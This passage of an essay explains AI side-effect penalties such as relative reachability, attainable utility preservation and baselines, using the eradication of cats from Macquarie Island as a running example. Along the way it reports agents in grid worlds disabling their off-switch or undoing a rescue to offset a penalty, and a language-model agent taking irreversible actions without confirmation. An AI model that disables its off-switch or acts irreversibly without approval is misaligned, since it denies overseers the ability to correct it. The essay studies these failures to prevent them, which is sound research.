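If the agent has no way to kill petrels, the penalty works for any λ between 0.5 and 1.6. Below that range the agent ignores the rabbits, and above it the agent leaves the cats alone. If it can kill petrels, the last plan scores best whenever λ is above a third, and no value of λ produces the result the managers want. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the safe range might be narrow or might not exist. Designers who started with a high weight and gradually lowered it could then go straight from an agent that does nothing to a dangerous one.

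### Compared with which island?

Offsetting depends on the baseline. The calculation above used an inaction baseline, the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Designers can also use the world's starting state as the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested both baselines in grid worlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time.

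In one example, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the eaten sushi counts as damage, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. This is called interference. In another example, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With the inaction baseline, the agent is penalised for departing from what would have happened if it had done nothing. The vase would have broken, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

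On Macquarie, the choice of baseline would have determined how much of the rabbit outbreak counted against the agent. Suppose that the loss of the virus adds one unit to the rabbits' growth in the example, with or without cats:

| Long-run change | Rabbits | Plants | Petrels | Total, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus fails, cats stay | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Virus fails, cats removed | +1.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
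| Difference made by removing cats | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0.9 |

When the penalty is measured against the starting state, it is 1.9 if the agent removes the cats and 1.6 if it does nothing. The agent therefore has a reason to control rabbits even if it never touches a cat. That would have been welcome on Macquarie, but the same baseline would also give the agent a reason to stop grey petrels from returning to nest.

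The inaction baseline gives a penalty of 0.9, provided that the agent knows what would have happened without the removal. Ecologists still disagree about that. If cats had not been keeping rabbit numbers down, removing them would have changed only the petrels, for a total penalty of 0.5. If someone wrongly assumed that the virus would have lasted, the penalty would be 1.9. The penalty therefore depends on assumptions about events that nobody could observe, and better mathematics can't settle them.

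Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, to stop offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalised only once for each change. After the vase has been saved, the new baseline includes a safe vase, so putting it back on the belt would bring a new penalty.

Many effects are delayed, so this version has to include a forecast of what each action will lead to. The table applies this version to the island. It leaves out the virus and assumes that the agent takes each step after the populations have settled.

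| After each step | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline, running total |
|---|---|---|
| Cats removed | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rabbits then returned to their old level | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Extra petrels then killed | 0 | 2.2 |

The stepwise baseline protects the petrels, but it also penalises the agent an extra 0.8 for repairing the damage done by rabbits. The agent would do better to remove the cats and control the rabbits in one step, for a penalty of 0.5, but nobody could have known in 1985 that rabbit control would need replacing.

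Some offsetting is therefore desirable. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase, so it should close the door. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

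Lindner and colleagues call offsetting an unsolved problem. They suggest using a causal diagram to identify the consequences of completing the task, which the agent may not undo, while letting it undo anything else. That would work for the vase and the door. But on the island, more petrels and more rabbits are both consequences of having no cats, so the rule would protect both or neither. Treating them differently requires knowing that people want petrels and don't want rabbits.

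### Measuring lost options

Adding up changes also treats temporary damage and extinction alike. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability, which penalises an agent for putting possible states of the world out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline. S is the set of all possible states, |S| is how many there are, and the sum runs over every state x in S. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. With the discount of 0.99 per step that the researchers used in some tests, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. The "max" means that only losses count.

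An earlier approach penalised the agent only for losing the ability to return to the baseline. The first irreversible act incurs the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no greater than for breaking one. It would give an agent that had already caused one extinction no reason to avoid a second.

Relative reachability only partly fixes this. Imagine an island with three native species, each either present or extinct, which makes eight possible states. In the version that ignores travel time, losing one species makes four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Losing a second raises the total to 0.75, and losing the third raises it to 0.875. Each extinction adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, so losing the last species adds the least. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to give some states more weight than others, which could correct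 this.

The measure distinguishes well between removing cats from Macquarie and exterminating its parakeet, because people could ship cats back to the island but can't bring back the parakeet. It is weaker on damage that is serious but temporary. The island's tussock grew back once the rabbits had gone, so the version that ignores time would have assigned no penalty to its loss.

Turner and colleagues developed a related measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent's reward becomes:

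R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designers supply some auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't have to pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward it could expect to earn in the long run on goal i if it took action a first. Both sums run over all the auxiliary goals, and dividing by the second sum puts the penalty on a common scale. If there is one auxiliary goal and an action reduces its attainable reward from 10 to 8, the fraction is 0.2. With λ at 0.67, the value used in the tests, the penalty is about 0.13.

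The auxiliary goals can be random because breaking a factory's equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified. In one grid world, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) protects the agent's own options, so it doesn't necessarily protect petrels. If an agent could easily breed and release petrels, AUP would penalise it only slightly for killing most of them, even if it never replaced them.

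### Results in simple worlds

Turner and colleagues compared the methods in five grid worlds:

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
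| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The comparison is a little unfair to relative reachability, which the researchers tested with the inaction baseline. They expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as well as losses. Both methods also had a perfect model of each world. A version of AUP that had to learn from experience failed the off-switch test.

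*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test that behaves more like an ecosystem. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for fragile green patterns, but the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent.

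In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents on four SafeLife tasks with a reward that did not account for green cells. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28% of the usual level | Higher |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
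| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. The team also tried a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value, much like the sum of changes on the island. It prevented more damage than AUP in two tasks where little changed by itself, though the agent earned less reward. In the task where new cells kept appearing, which is more like a real island, the agent usually earned no reward because it was penalised for changes it hadn't caused.

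AUP had limits too. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. They had expected extra auxiliary goals to help, but using four or eight worked worse than using one, and they didn't know why.

### Counting only losses

A penalty that counts only losses would work much better in the island example. Removing the cats would incur a penalty of 0.2 for the plant losses, and removing them while controlling rabbits would incur none. With the same costs as before and an inaction baseline, the agent controls the rabbits whenever λ is above 1. It never gains by killing petrels, and it removes the cats however high λ is.

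Turner and colleagues penalise gains in what an agent can achieve, as well as losses, because the agent might otherwise disable its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve nothing if it does nothing. Disabling the switch increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone ignores that increase. Both methods that counted only losses failed the off-switch test. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also defends counting gains for a similar reason, that it removes incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

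The two aims are compatible if designers treat them separately. They could penalise gains in the agent's power but only losses in the ecosystem, since a recovering petrel colony doesn't help an agent resist correction. But someone would then have to list the species that matter. Some losses are also acceptable, such as the decline in brown skuas on Macquarie Island once the rabbits they ate were gone.

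### When doing nothing is the danger

The stepwise baseline never penalises an agent for doing nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that an agent driving a car might therefore conclude that taking its hands off the wheel was the least disruptive choice. On Macquarie, without penalty, an agent responsible for releasing the rabbit virus could have stopped at any time, and one responsible for the cats could have left them to eat tens of thousands of seabirds a year.

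Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tested this kind of conflict in a grid world. The agent's task is to reach a goal, and it can free a person trapped in a large vat only by smashing the vat. In the simplest layout, the vat stands on the shortest route to the goal. An agent with no side-effect penalty smashed the vat and freed the person 98.7% of the time, but only because it was taking that route. With a penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%.

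The researchers then added a reward based on the other person's welfare, and the rate rose to 99.8%. When the vat was empty, the agent with both terms left it intact 99.2% of the time, so the penalty still discouraged needless damage. The grid world is tiny, but Macquarie's managers faced the same conflict, because they could save the petrels only by making a large and deliberate change. A penalty for change gives an agent no reason to rescue a species that is dying out without its involvement, so the agent also needs some positive reason to value that species.

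### Forecasts, real agents and tools

*Low impact agency* (2023) divides the problem into choosing a baseline, choosing a measure and modelling an action's effects. In ecology, the modelling may be the hardest part. If an agent's model omitted that cats eat rabbits, it would predict only that petrels would increase by 0.5. The penalty would then discourage the increase in petrels, which is a benefit, without accounting for the harm caused by more rabbits.

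An agent can learn without a model, but only through repeated trials. The AUP agent that learned this way in the grid worlds practised 6,000 times, whereas an agency can eradicate an island's cats only once. Weather is also chaotic, and Lindner and colleagues explain that in a chaotic world almost any action leads to a very different future, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting and a weak one allows real damage. Like Armstrong and Levinstein before them, they suggest comparing the probabilities of different outcomes instead of two exact futures.

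Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, concludes that impact measures are limited to fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they require someone to observe the state of the world. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take without human involvement, and raise the limit only as experience shows that shorter sequences are safe. This approach doesn't require defining a state. It would help less with slow effects. Rabbit numbers on Macquarie Island took years to peak, so a check soon after the final action would have found little wrong.

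In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) teach language-model agents what their tools do by labelling each tool according to whether it only calculates, reads information, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. Sending an email is irreversible because the recipient may already have read it. An agent must get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action.

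Before training, a small open model took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks, and it changed unrelated items in 10% of the tasks. After training, it completed 99% of the tasks with no such violations. This behaviour transferred only partly to an online shop with unfamiliar tools, apparently because the model had linked it to the names of the tools used in training.

Labelling tools is more practical than any measure of the whole world, but the labels describe only a tool's direct effects. A tool for killing cats would be labelled "irreversible", but the label would not cover the effect on rabbits, and Macquarie's managers would have confirmed the tool's use every time.

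Penalties can reduce indirect harm when designers know whom to protect, as in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment on agents sharing computer code. Under the penalty, the agents in a position to help still completed 98–99% of their own tasks.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) keeps the inaction baseline but measures value instead of change. An outcome is harmful if people would have been better off without the agent. It is more catastrophic the closer its value falls to that of a world with no connection to what people want. By this standard, the petrels' recovery would count as a gain, and a broken vase would be harmful but hardly catastrophic. The definition is meant for analysing risks, and an agent could use it as a penalty only if it already knew what people value.

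### Asking people and limiting optimisation

Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback. This suits the island example well, because the agent would report that it expected more rabbits, fewer plants and more petrels, instead of just weighing a penalty of 0.9 against its reward. Managers could reply that they wanted the petrels but not the rabbits, which no formula could determine. However, the agent would have to forecast the rabbits, and managers would have to answer before the damage was done. Because almost any action has side effects, the agent might also ask so often that people stopped reading its questions.

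Designers could also limit how far the agent pursues its objective. In the invented fishery, catching slightly less than the maximum saved the seabird without anyone having to measure the effect on it. But this works only when a partial result is useful. It would not work for eradicating cats, because removing only 70% of them leaves the rest to breed.

A more general version, called quantilisation, has the agent choose from its best options instead of always taking the top one. Krakovna and colleagues think this can help to prevent side effects, although it doesn't measure them. It makes extreme plans, such as killing petrels to improve a score, less likely. It offers little protection against ordinary mistakes. If most of the plans that look good remove the cats and overlook the rabbits, the agent will probably choose one of those.
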